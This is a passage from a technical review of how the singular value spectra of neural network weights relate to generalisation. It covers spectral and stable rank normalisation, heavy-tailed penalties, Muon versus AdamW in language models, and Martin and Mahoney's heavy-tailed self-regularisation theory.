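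The comparison is still imperfect because most of these networks had their learning rate cut at fixed epochs, and a network that reaches 99 per cent just after a cut may do better on test data than one that reaches it just before. Even so, this is the best evidence from classifiers that the spectrum affects generalisation itself, and it suggests that faster decay improves it.

Another test measured the generalisation gap in AlexNet at a learning rate of 0.1. The gap narrowed steadily as the stable rank limit c decreased, but test error was lowest at c = 0.5 and rose when c was reduced further. Very low stable rank therefore reduced overfitting but worsened the fit. Liu and colleagues found that a wide GAN discriminator memorised its training images when all its singular values were equal, which is when stable rank is highest.

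### How training conditions change the result

The advantage of low stable rank depends on the learning rate. The first row below shows ResNet-110's accuracies at a learning rate of 0.1, and the other rows show them at 0.01.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Ordinary training | Spectral normalisation | c = 0.5 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | 72.4% | 71.5% | about 73% for the better setting | not given separately |
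| 0.01 | yes | 70.4% | 71.35% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 0.01 | no | 69.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 69.3% |

At the lower learning rate with weight decay, spectral normalisation did best and stable rank normalisation hardly improved on ordinary training. Without weight decay, all four methods gave nearly the same accuracy. This suggests that low stable rank does not always improve generalisation, since its benefit disappeared when the learning rate changed.

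Batch normalisation is one reason training conditions matter so much. It cancels any change in the overall scale of the layer before it, so dividing that layer's weights by their spectral norm does not change what the layer can compute. Yet spectral normalisation lowered the accuracy of ResNet-110 by 0.9 points at the higher learning rate. Except in the final layer, which has no batch normalisation after it, the method can affect accuracy only by changing the course of training. Stable rank normalisation includes the same division, so part of its effect may also come from changes to the course of training.

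Jia et al. raise small singular values while Sanyal et al. shrink them, yet both methods improved WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. These results need not conflict, because a single spectrum can meet both methods' constraints. If a layer's largest singular value is 1.5 and all the others are 0.75, every value lies within the wide band that Jia et al. allow, and the stable rank is only about 25 per cent of the maximum. Neither study reports the stable ranks of its trained classifiers, so the two methods may have reached similar spectra from different starting points.

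Sanyal and colleagues also evaluated three formulas used to bound the generalisation gap. Stable rank normalisation gave the lowest values in most cases. For WideResNet-28-10, the logarithm of the quantity in the Neyshabur bound was 11.18 after ordinary training, 4.5 with spectral normalisation and 4.4 with stable rank normalisation at c = 0.3. Nearly all the reduction came from spectral normalisation, which slightly lowered this network's test accuracy.

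These values are also weak evidence because the formula contains the spectral norms and stable ranks that the methods reduce, so its value could fall without any change in how well the network generalises. *Position* (2025) found that many popular measures of this kind reverse their trends after harmless changes to training. Test accuracy at equal training accuracy is more informative because it does not depend on any of these formulas.

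### Memorising random labels

A network can learn random labels only by memorising them, so its training accuracy on them measures how readily it memorises. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to the CIFAR-100 images and trained WideResNet-28-10 for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Method | Training error on random labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.22% |
| Spectral normalisation | 17.24% |
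| Stable rank normalisation, c = 0.3 | 29.04% |

Test accuracy on this task is about 1 per cent for any network, so the generalisation gap was about 98 percentage points with ordinary training and 70 with stable rank normalisation. ResNet-110 and AlexNet also showed less memorisation at lower stable rank.

This fits an experiment by Rosseau and colleagues, in which networks with nearly equal singular values memorised random labels best. Both results suggest that flatter spectra make it easier to fit arbitrary data. However, Sanyal and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of epochs, so their networks may have been able to memorise, only more slowly. They acknowledge that a similar test on ResNet-110 in effect combined their method with early stopping, a common way to prevent overfitting.

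Slow memorisation of random labels can still be useful if the network learns real labels at a normal speed, and these networks did reach 99 per cent training accuracy on real labels. But resistance to random labels does not reliably predict test accuracy. In the main comparison on real labels, WideResNet-28-10 had slightly higher test accuracy with ordinary training than with spectral normalisation, even though it memorised random labels far more readily with ordinary training.

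### Penalties that favour heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation led to another way of hastening the decay. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), smaller batches gave a small image classifier heavier-tailed spectra and better test accuracy. Batch size also changes the noise in the gradients, so this does not show that the spectra caused the improvement. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, acted on the spectra directly by adding penalties to the training objective. They tried four:

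- the stable rank of the layer;
- "weighted alpha", which is α·log λ_max, where λ_max is the largest squared singular value;
- a power-law penalty, α times the sum of the logarithms of the larger squared singular values;
- a Fréchet penalty, λ_max^(−α), which shrinks when the largest singular value grows.

The power-law penalty is nearly the reverse of the D-optimal regulariser that Jiang and colleagues used in GANs. Both add up logarithms of singular values, but with opposite signs, so the power-law penalty pushes values down instead of up. (Xiao and colleagues apply theirs to only half of the singular values.)

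Penalising weighted alpha does not control decay alone, because weighted alpha also depends on the scale of the weights. If α is 4 and λ_max is 10, the penalty is 9.2. Shrinking the whole matrix until λ_max is 2 lowers the penalty to 2.8 without changing the ratios between singular values. Training can therefore reduce this penalty partly by making the weights smaller, as ordinary weight decay does.

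The table compares test accuracies for a small fully connected network and for ResNet-18. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Method | Small network, KMNIST | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 89.19% | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 89.27% | 55.27% | 92.78% |
| Stable rank penalty | 89.48% | 55.82% | 93.19% |
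| Weighted alpha | 89.60% | 55.72% | 93.04% |
| Power-law penalty | 89.58% | 55.44% | 92.85% |
| Fréchet penalty | 89.64% | 55.45% | 93.07% |

All four penalties improved on training without regularisation, but weight decay did nearly as well and sometimes better. On ResNet-18 it beat every heavy-tailed penalty except the one on stable rank, which led by 0.04 points, less than the standard error of either result. The stable rank penalty had a clearer lead of 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 with the small network, and it also did best in a fourth test with LeNet-5, an early convolutional network.

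Xiao and colleagues defined the penalties for fully connected layers only. ResNet-18 consists mostly of convolutional layers, and they added another fully connected layer to it, so the result shows little about the spectra of the rest of the network. They report test accuracy but not training accuracy or the generalisation gap, so slightly better optimisation could explain gains of this size. The choice of penalty strength could also explain them.

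### Networks that start with different spectra

Mason-Williams and colleagues controlled the spectrum by choosing the singular values before training. They used MNIST to train a network with five hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. With ordinary training, the network reached 96.8 per cent test accuracy.

The first experiment divided each layer's random initial singular values by the largest, then varied how steeply the values fell, from a flat spectrum to a single nonzero singular value. It used 41 degrees of steepness with ten random seeds each, for a total of 410 networks. All the weights were then free to change during training.

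Networks that started with steep spectra, at α between about 1 and 3, failed to reach good test accuracy, and their α hardly changed during training. The other networks learned the task, including those that started with flatter spectra than usual, at α above 6. In those networks, α fell towards the range from 2 to 6 during training, but some ended above it and still performed well.

Slow decay at the start was therefore safe, but extremely fast decay was harmful. The harm appears to be a failure of optimisation, because almost no signal or gradient passes through several layers that each have only one nonzero singular value. A network in this state does badly on both training and test data, so its low test accuracy is not evidence of a large generalisation gap. The results are also consistent with the case for dynamical isometry at initialisation.

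### Networks with frozen singular values

In the second experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, froze the singular values in Σ throughout training and trained only the singular vectors in U and V. They chose Σ so that the fitted α of every layer lay between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and trained ten networks for each range. They found no meaningful difference in test accuracy between the three groups. The networks with the largest α reached 90.2 per cent.

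This seems to be strong evidence that the rate of decay does not matter. For a hundred singular values that follow a power law exactly, the stable rank is about 31 at α = 4, 70 at α = 11 and 82 at α = 19, so a higher α means a flatter spectrum. If flatter spectra improved accuracy, the third group should have been the most accurate.

But the three groups may have had nearly the same spectra. Mason-Williams and colleagues obtained the singular values by sampling from the network's ordinary random initialisation until they got the α they wanted. In a large random square matrix, the stable rank is close to a quarter of the width in almost every sample, but the fitted α can still vary widely because it depends on where the fitting procedure places the start of the tail. If the samples were used without further changes, the experiment shows that α is a poor guide to performance, but it hardly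 tests the effect of slow decay.

In a third experiment, the spectrum was certainly flat at the start, because every singular value was 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained different parts of the decomposition for 30 epochs while freezing the rest.

| Parts that trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Σ only | 37.2% |
| U only | 93.2% |
| V only | 94.9% |
| U and V, with all singular values frozen at 1 | 95.5% |
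| U and Σ | 96.5% |
| Σ and V | 97.4% |
| U, Σ and V | 97.5% |

A network can thus learn MNIST well without any singular value decay. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the singular vectors matter most, and that training the singular values as well brings only marginal gains. Parameter counts partly explain the first conclusion, because a network that trains only Σ can adjust just 2,570 singular values, whereas the full weight matrices have about 1.46 million entries.

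Allowing the singular values to change cut test error from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent, a relative reduction of more than 40 per cent. The largest singular values grew and the stable rank gradually fell, so some decay accompanied the better results. The spectra still stayed much flatter than those of ordinarily trained networks, with an average α of about 34.

Optimisation could also account for this gain. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs at a low learning rate, and only layers with free singular values could strengthen their signals. A longer run would show whether the frozen network catches up. The accuracy of 95.5 per cent with a flat spectrum is also well above the 90.2 per cent in the second experiment, but the spectra differed in scale as well as decay. If the frozen random spectra kept their usual size, the root-mean-square singular value of their square layers was about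 0.58 instead of 1. A further experiment could separate the effect of decay from those of scale and training speed by freezing several spectra with different rates of decay but the same Frobenius norm, then comparing the networks at equal training accuracy.

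## Muon and other training methods that flatten spectra in language models

The classifier experiments directly set or limited the singular values of the weights. In language models, most of the evidence comes from a less direct method, the optimiser Muon, which gives every update to a weight matrix a flat spectrum. Weights trained with Muon usually have slower singular value decay than those trained with AdamW, the standard optimiser, but their spectra are still far from flat. Models trained with Muon often learn more from the same amount of text, but several studies attribute this to how Muon divides its steps among directions, and the spectrum of the finished weights plays no part in their explanations. Most of the experiments also measure how fast a model learns, which is weak evidence about generalisation.

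### How Muon works

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Validation loss is the same average on text kept out of training. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which large models process billions or trillions of tokens.

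For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, called the momentum matrix. If this matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon drops Σ and updates the weights by

W ← W − η·UVᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the momentum matrix has singular values (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125). Gradient descent with momentum would move the weights eight times as far along the first direction as along the fourth. Muon moves them equally far along all four. AdamW ignores singular directions and, like Adam, scales the step for each weight separately.

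Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, much like those that controllable orthogonalisation applies to classifier weights. AdamW usually still trains the token embeddings, the output layer and any non-matrix parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. It reports that Muon needs about half as many gradient steps as AdamW to reach the same validation loss.

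### Flat updates and flat weights

A flat update, whose singular values are all equal, can make the spectrum of a weight matrix either flatter or steeper. Suppose the matrix has singular values (3, 1, 1), and the update has the same singular directions and singular values of 0.5. Adding 0.5 to each value gives (3.5, 1.5, 1.5) and raises the stable rank from 1.22 to 1.37. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) and lowers the stable rank to 1.08.

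Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, use the same starting spectrum to show that Muon does not always flatten weight spectra. They analyse a simplified regression problem in which the weights already fit the data. In this setting, each singular value shrinks at a rate between 0 and η, depending on how tightly the data constrain its direction. The spectrum flattens only if the large singular values shrink sufficiently faster than the small ones.

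Flat updates also accumulate unevenly, so one direction can dominate their sum. Suppose each update moves the weights by η along two directions, always with the same sign along the first but with a random sign along the second. After 10,000 steps, the weights have moved by 10,000η along the first direction and typically by about 100η along the second.

Measurements on a larger model are consistent with this. *NuMuon* (2026) tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with Muon on 16.8 billion tokens. The stable ranks stayed at a small fraction of their maximum throughout training.

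Muon seems to slow the decay relative to Adam and AdamW. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that, in a model with 160 million parameters, Muon raised the entropy of the singular values and reduced the largest few values' share of the spectrum. *Parallax* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that Muon leaves weight matrices better conditioned, whereas those trained with AdamW can rapidly lose effective rank. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) plotted the singular values of three attention matrices in a trained LLaMA model with 0.5 billion parameters. They describe Muon's distributions as regularised and AdamW's as not, but do not quantify the difference.

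Chen and colleagues also proved that Muon with weight decay limits the weights directly. In the version they analyse, a step gives

W_new = (W + ηO) / (1 + ηλ),

where O is the flat update and λ sets the strength of the decay. If the largest singular value of W is at most 1/λ, that of W_new is at most (1/λ + η)/(1 + ηλ), which is exactly 1/λ. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 2, every singular value fell below the limit of 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limit also held in language models with 100 and 300 million parameters.

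The 1/λ cap applies to the spectral norm, so it does not determine how the other singular values decay. If the singular directions stay fixed, the singular value of a direction that every update pushes the same way settles at 1/λ, and that of a direction whose average push is half as strong settles at half that value. Weight decay therefore equalises singular values only across directions that training pushes with similar consistency. With a small λ, the cap may never matter. Beneventano and colleagues used λ = 0.01, which gives a cap of 100.

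### A direct comparison on text and images

Beneventano and colleagues compared the two optimisers on weight spectra and performance. They trained NanoGPT, a small open-source GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, for 5,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table describes the attention input projection, the matrix that prepares each token's features for comparison with other tokens.

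| Measure | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 58.0 | 22.2 |
| Sum of singular values | 655.7 | 386.0 |

Effective rank here means (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). It gives small singular values more influence than stable rank does and is never lower than stable rank. The entropy of the singular values was also higher under Muon in every type of layer and at every checkpoint, by an average of 0.38 nats. Spreading the same spectrum over 46 per cent more directions would raise the entropy by roughly that amount.

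The Frobenius norm can also be calculated from the two rows of the table, by dividing the sum of the singular values by the square root of the effective rank. It is about 86 for Muon and 82 for AdamW, assuming that both rows describe the same matrix. The optimisers therefore produced weights of almost the same overall size that differed mainly in the shape of their spectra. This is a cleaner comparison than most of the GAN experiments, where slower decay usually came with larger signals.

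However, neither matrix had a nearly flat spectrum. This layer's maximum effective rank is 768, and a random Gaussian matrix of the same size has an effective rank above 500. If the weights were initialised randomly in the usual way, Muon only slowed the loss of effective rank.

Beneventano and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon on text and images, using three seeds per optimiser. They trained a small NanoGPT on Shakespeare and a small vision transformer, which treats image patches much as a language model treats tokens, on CIFAR-10, matching the architecture and training budget. On text, AdamW's stable rank collapsed while Muon's did not, and Muon reached a lower validation loss. On images, stable rank did not fall with either optimiser, and AdamW did better.

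They conclude that flat updates help when many directions need to stay active, but can be unnecessary or harmful when the useful spectrum has few dimensions or is already well conditioned. Their matrix-sensing experiments, which recover a matrix from too few measurements to determine it, support part of this account. Muon consistently reached flatter solutions than a method that minimises the sum of the singular values. In ten random problems, the singular values of Muon's solutions added up to 1.29 to 2.02 times the minimum. Gradient descent with steps of the same size did not reproduce this behaviour, so step size alone does not explain it.

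The evidence from language models is much more limited. The OpenWebText comparison used one seed and the same learning rate, 0.0006, for both optimisers, although their best rates can differ greatly. Beneventano and colleagues report which optimiser had the lower validation loss but not the size of the difference. An AI system carried out the research and wrote all but one section of the paper, while the human researchers inspected its proofs and experimental logs. One figure, meant to show how closely the updates align with the weights, is still a placeholder.

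The reversal on images is not a general rule either. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two language models and two vision transformers. One vision transformer was trained on CIFAR-100 with balanced classes, and the other on a version in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Given equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. AdamW did better on language for equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With one setting picked at random from a fixed pool, its expected shortfall was 13.66 per cent, against 7.52 per cent for AdamW.

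### Updates that are only partly flat

If Muon's advantage came from the flat spectrum of its updates, making them less flat should make Muon perform worse. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delving into Muon and Beyond* using updates of the form UΣᵖVᵀ, where p = 1 leaves the spectrum unchanged, p = 0 flattens it completely, and values in between flatten it partly. They applied each version to the momentum matrix, which Muon uses, and to the update that Adam would make. The table shows the effect on an update with singular values (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) and their results.

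| p | Singular values of the update | Stable rank | Result on momentum | Result on Adam's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 1.33 | least stable | ordinary Adam, strong |
| 1/2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | 1.88 | more stable than p = 1 | strong, stable at slightly more learning rates |
| 1/4 | 1, 0.84, 0.71, 0.59 | 2.56 | best performance | little benefit |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 | ordinary Muon, most stable | worse |

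Qi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 200,000 steps, tuning the learning rate for the weight matrices separately for each version. Muon had no significant advantage over Adam. Complete flattening made training with momentum much more stable, but once training was stable, partial flattening gave better results. They suggest that Muon takes steps that are too small along the informative leading directions and amplifies noise along weak ones. They left out weight decay, so their results may not apply to the usual form of Muon.

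In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the weak directions. They saved models at several points in training, split each momentum matrix into its singular directions, and measured which step size along each direction would lower the loss most on a different batch of text. The best step size for the leading direction was small, about the size of the learning rate in use. For most other directions, it was several times larger.

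On this account, gradient descent does badly because it takes its largest steps in the directions where large steps most easily raise the loss. Adam partly corrects this and Muon corrects it further, but Muon's steps along the weaker directions are still too small. Wu and colleagues therefore built SAMuon, which keeps Muon's step size along the leading direction and takes larger steps along the rest. In models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, it reached Muon's final validation loss with 13.3 to 24.0 per cent fewer tokens.

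Both modified optimisers beat Muon, although Qi and colleagues' version takes its largest steps along the leading directions and SAMuon takes its smallest step there. The two experiments differ in weight decay, training length and implementation of Muon, and no experiment has tested both optimisers under the same conditions to show which difference matters. Beneventano and colleagues also cite work by Shumaylov and colleagues in which updates with random or inverted spectra performed about as well as Muon's. Muon's effectiveness therefore probably doesn't depend on exactly flat spectra. It may still depend on taking substantial steps along the weaker directions, since Wu and colleagues cite another study in which removing the weakest directions from Muon's updates made it perform markedly worse.

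### Curvature, learning rates and simpler problems

A related explanation concerns the curvature of the loss. When an update Z is subtracted from the weights, the loss falls by approximately

⟨G, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, H[Z]⟩.

The first term measures how well the update follows the gradient G. The second is a curvature penalty that depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms in a 124-million-parameter NanoGPT, comparing the optimisers at equal validation loss. The first term and the size of the updates were similar for Muon and Adam, but the curvature along Adam's updates was on average 1.76 times as high as along Muon's. For example, if the first term is 1 and Muon's penalty is 0.3, Adam's penalty is about 0.53, so Muon's step lowers the loss by 0.70 and Adam's by 0.47.

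This explains the faster progress without referring to the spectrum of the weights. It also agrees with the measurements of Wu and colleagues, because an update concentrated on the leading direction moves the weights where the curvature is highest.

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*, instead credit Muon's tolerance of high learning rates. They prove that Muon's largest safe learning rate equals gradient descent's multiplied by the average singular value of the gradient. Comparing learning rates is less informative than comparing how far the weights move, because multiplying the loss by ten also multiplies the ratio between the rates by ten. Under the same assumptions, Muon's longest safe step is never longer than gradient descent's. For a gradient with singular values (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125), it is about a fifth shorter.

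The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. In a small CIFAR-10 classifier, Muon stayed stable at learning rates that made gradient descent diverge, and it learned faster even when each method used its own best rate. But the comparison did not include AdamW, so the results do not explain Muon's advantage over it.

In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) compared optimisers on a simpler problem than training a neural network. They used each optimiser to reproduce a 100-by-100 matrix as a product of two smaller ones, tuned every learning rate and ran three seeds. The condition numbers in the table exclude the target's zero singular values.

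| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-15 target, condition number 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Rank-15 target, condition number 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
| Target with 80% of entries hidden, condition number 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Factors without negative entries, rank 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.48 |

The numbers are final losses, so lower is better. Muon won clearly only when the factors could not contain negative numbers. Parviz and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates make the factors less likely to duplicate one another. They also found that comparing the optimisers at one default learning rate gave the wrong ranking in nearly all of their 19 settings. This is a reason to be cautious about the OpenWebText comparison.

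The first row does not fit well with the view that Muon does best when many directions must stay active. All 15 directions of that target are equally strong, so the factor needs a flat spectrum, yet Muon's loss was about 100,000 times higher than AdamW's. This is probably because Muon's updates do not shrink as the gradient does, which makes it hard to settle on an exact solution. Muon's loss of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ is still tiny, and a language model never comes near an exact solution, so this weakness may matter little in pretraining.

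### Learning speed and generalisation

A lower validation loss in pretraining is mostly evidence of faster learning. When a model sees each text about once, every batch is new to it, so the loss just before the update estimates the loss on new text from the same source. Training loss measured this way should nearly equal validation loss, so the generalisation gap is close to zero for both Muon and AdamW. If the model trained with Muon has the lower validation loss after ten billion tokens, it has learned more from them, and the one trained with AdamW might reach the same loss later.

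A single update can still overfit the batch that produced it. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker directions seemed to tolerate much larger steps when they measured the loss on that same batch, and they attribute much of this to refitting the batch. On different text, these directions still tolerated larger steps than Muon takes, so they carry information that applies to new data. This supports the idea that weak directions are worth keeping, but the finding is about directions in the updates, not slow decay in the trained weights.

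Flat updates may be especially useful for language because they help models learn rare facts. Suppose a model is learning two unrelated facts, and one appears 99 times as often as the other. If each fact contributes its own singular direction to the gradient, the singular values are in a ratio of 99 to 1. Gradient descent learns the common fact far faster, while Muon takes equal steps towards both. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* reports that Muon learns rare items better than Adam. Wang and colleagues found that Muon's curvature advantage over Adam grew when they made artificial training text more unbalanced. A model that has learned more rare facts will do better on new text that contains them, but this improvement comes from fitting the training data more evenly and does not require a smaller generalisation gap.

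*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) concludes that Muon also has an advantage in transfer to other data. Two models could perform equally well on data from their original source but differ on other data. If Muon's advantage remained when both models had the same loss on their original data, it would reflect more than faster learning.

Experiments with repeated data come closest to measuring generalisation. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but gets new ones right only much later. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) studied this in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder of a − b after division by 113. In successful runs, the delay before the networks generalised averaged 12,544 steps with Muon and 30,100 with AdamW. Faster fitting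 cannot explain this difference, because the networks fitted the training set within 200 to 800 steps with either optimiser.

Muon's lead was smaller and less certain at the settings chosen for closer study. Over five seeds, Muon took a median of 5,400 steps and AdamW took 8,300, though the fastest AdamW run took only 4,000. The choice of settings also favoured Muon. The experimenters used the fastest AdamW setting that had stayed stable in the initial search, but no Muon setting had stayed stable, so they used the fastest Muon setting regardless of stability.

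Muon's networks found a general solution sooner than AdamW's but did not reliably keep it. On the subtraction task, the Muon network's accuracy fell below 95 per cent in 18 later evaluations, once to 1.52 per cent, while the AdamW network's accuracy never fell below 95 per cent. It is unclear whether slower singular value decay in the weights contributed to either the earlier generalisation or the later drops in accuracy, because changing the optimiser changes the whole course of training. A more direct test would be to train networks with both optimisers on repeated data, stop at the same training loss, and check whether the networks with slower decay had smaller generalisation gaps.

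## What the spectra of trained networks reveal about test performance

Regularisers and optimisers change singular value decay, but ordinary training also shapes the spectrum, and some researchers ask whether the resulting spectrum predicts test performance. The best-known theory links good performance to faster decay by rank, the opposite of the slow-decay hypothesis. Results from thousands of image classifiers suggest the same link when the effect of depth is set aside. However, a layer's spectrum can change drastically while the network loses little accuracy, and small singular values sometimes carry information that the network needs.

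### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Weight matrices start out random, and the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the singular values of a large random matrix. If the matrix has n rows and m columns, with n ≥ m, its singular values lie between s(1 − √(m/n)) and s(1 + √(m/n)), where s depends on the size of the entries. For a 1,024-by-512 matrix, the range is 0.29s to 1.71s. Researchers call the singular values in this range the bulk.

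Training pushes some singular values out of the bulk of the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation attributes the heavy-tailed spectra of large, well-trained networks to correlations that the weights acquire during training. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues' summary of the theory, most layers of a well-trained network have a power-law exponent α between 2 and 6. A value below 2 indicates overfitting, and a value above 6 indicates that the layer has learned too little.

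A smaller α means faster decay by rank, so under this theory a nearly flat spectrum is a sign of poor training. For a hundred singular values that follow a power law exactly, the range of α from 2 to 6 corresponds to a stable rank between 5 and 49 per cent of the maximum. The GAN discriminators that Jiang and colleagues trained with their divergence regulariser had stable ranks of about 89 per cent, far above this range and so on the "undertrained" side. Faster decay is not always better under this theory, however, because α also has a lower limit of 2.

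Much of the evidence comes from collections of pretrained models. In 2021, Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared many image models without using any training or test data. According to Wilson and colleagues, four measures averaged over a network's layers strongly predicted its quality among related models: the squared Frobenius norm, the squared spectral norm, α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, and the sum of the eigenvalues raised to the power α. All four depend on the scale of the weights, so their success is not evidence about decay alone. Later work extended the approach to language models, and other researchers have used α to choose learning rates for individual layers and to decide which layers to prune.

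The power law does not always hold. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) trained three types of small image classifier for which an earlier statistical test had rejected a heavy tail. They repeated the test on the fully connected layers of AlexNet, the largest of the three, and it again rejected a heavy tail. Martin and Mahoney expect heavy tails mainly in larger networks, so this result limits where their theory applies more than it refutes the theory.

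### An explanation based on the final layer

Wilson and colleagues tried to explain why the spectrum should predict quality. They divided a network into its final weight matrix and the earlier layers, which turn each input into a list of features. They argued that with better features, final weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would be more likely to fit the training data. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, so better features give a lower value.

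Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues prove that the final weights are enough for comparing models trained on the same data, provided that each model fits its data exactly and uses the smallest final weights that do so. For a final layer with m outputs and singular values σ₁, …, σ_m, the free energy is then, up to terms that cancel in the comparison,

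(c/2m)·(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) − (1/2m)·(log σ₁² + … + log σ_m²) + ½ log(2π/c).

The constant c sets how small the weights should be in advance. The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises singular values close to zero. Choosing the c that gives the lowest free energy for each model leaves

constant + ½ log( arithmetic mean of the σ² / geometric mean of the σ² ).

The two means are equal only when all the singular values are equal, so this quantity is lowest for a flat spectrum. Relative to that minimum, the spectrum (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7) scores 0.02 and the spectrum (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) scores 0.49. The measure, from a paper written to explain the success of heavy tails, therefore favours slow decay in the final layer.

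Across pretrained ImageNet classifiers, the measure's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71, stronger than those of the earlier heavy-tail measures. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so neither language result is conclusive. There was no correlation for vision transformers or for models that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer.

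The ImageNet result may also partly reflect the shape of the final layer. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that a random final layer with 1,000 outputs would score about 0.5 above the minimum if it had 1,000 input features, but only about 0.15 above it with 2,000. Wider models would therefore score better even before training, and they are often more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues connect the measure to heavy tails by describing the spectrum with a family of distributions that has two main parameters, κ and β. Raising κ or lowering β, with the other fixed, makes the tail heavier. They prove that for any κ there is a best ratio κ/β, and that at this ratio the free energy falls as κ rises. In the limiting case they analyse, where the smallest eigenvalues approach zero, the mean squared singular value at the best ratio is 1/c for every κ. With the mean fixed, the free energy can fall only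 if the geometric mean rises, which means that the singular values are becoming more equal. The theorem therefore does not show that faster decay by rank is better.

Wilson and colleagues also followed the measure during training. In ResNet-50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlations with test loss were 0.93 and 0.98. However, they set c from the size of the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. If only the scale of the weights changed during training, this choice would make the measure reach its minimum at that same epoch, so the choice of c produces part of the agreement. When they chose c separately at each epoch, without looking at test error, the correlation was poor.

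### Changing the spectrum without changing the function

Mason-Williams and colleagues object that a measure of quality should not change when the network's function stays the same. The simplest test is the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies one weight matrix by a positive number b and divides the next by b. Multiplying a vector by b does not change which of its entries are negative, so ReLU(bz) = b·ReLU(z), and a network f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x) keeps its function:

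(W₂/b)·ReLU(bW₁x) = (W₂/b)·b·ReLU(W₁x) = f(x).

The norms change with b, so none of the four measures from the 2021 comparison is a universal test of quality, although they may still rank networks trained in similar ways.

Stable rank and the standard estimate of α pass the test because they depend only on ratios between eigenvalues. The final-layer measure of Wilson and colleagues passes only if c is chosen separately for each network rather than fixed.

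To test α itself, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained their MNIST network with five hidden layers from 100 random starts. The average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. They then replaced one layer at a time, either with its weights from before training or with new random weights from the same distribution, and left the other layers unchanged. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original 96.8 per cent.

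| Layer replaced | Its own initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| Second | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| Third | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| Fifth | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| Output | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its initial weights left the network working, but often raised that layer's α far above 6. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones cut accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of guessing, yet the replaced layer had an α of around 5 in a noticeable share of these networks. Such values arise by chance. Among 10,000 random 512-by-512 layers, the median α was 9.0, but 17 per cent had an α between 2 and 6.

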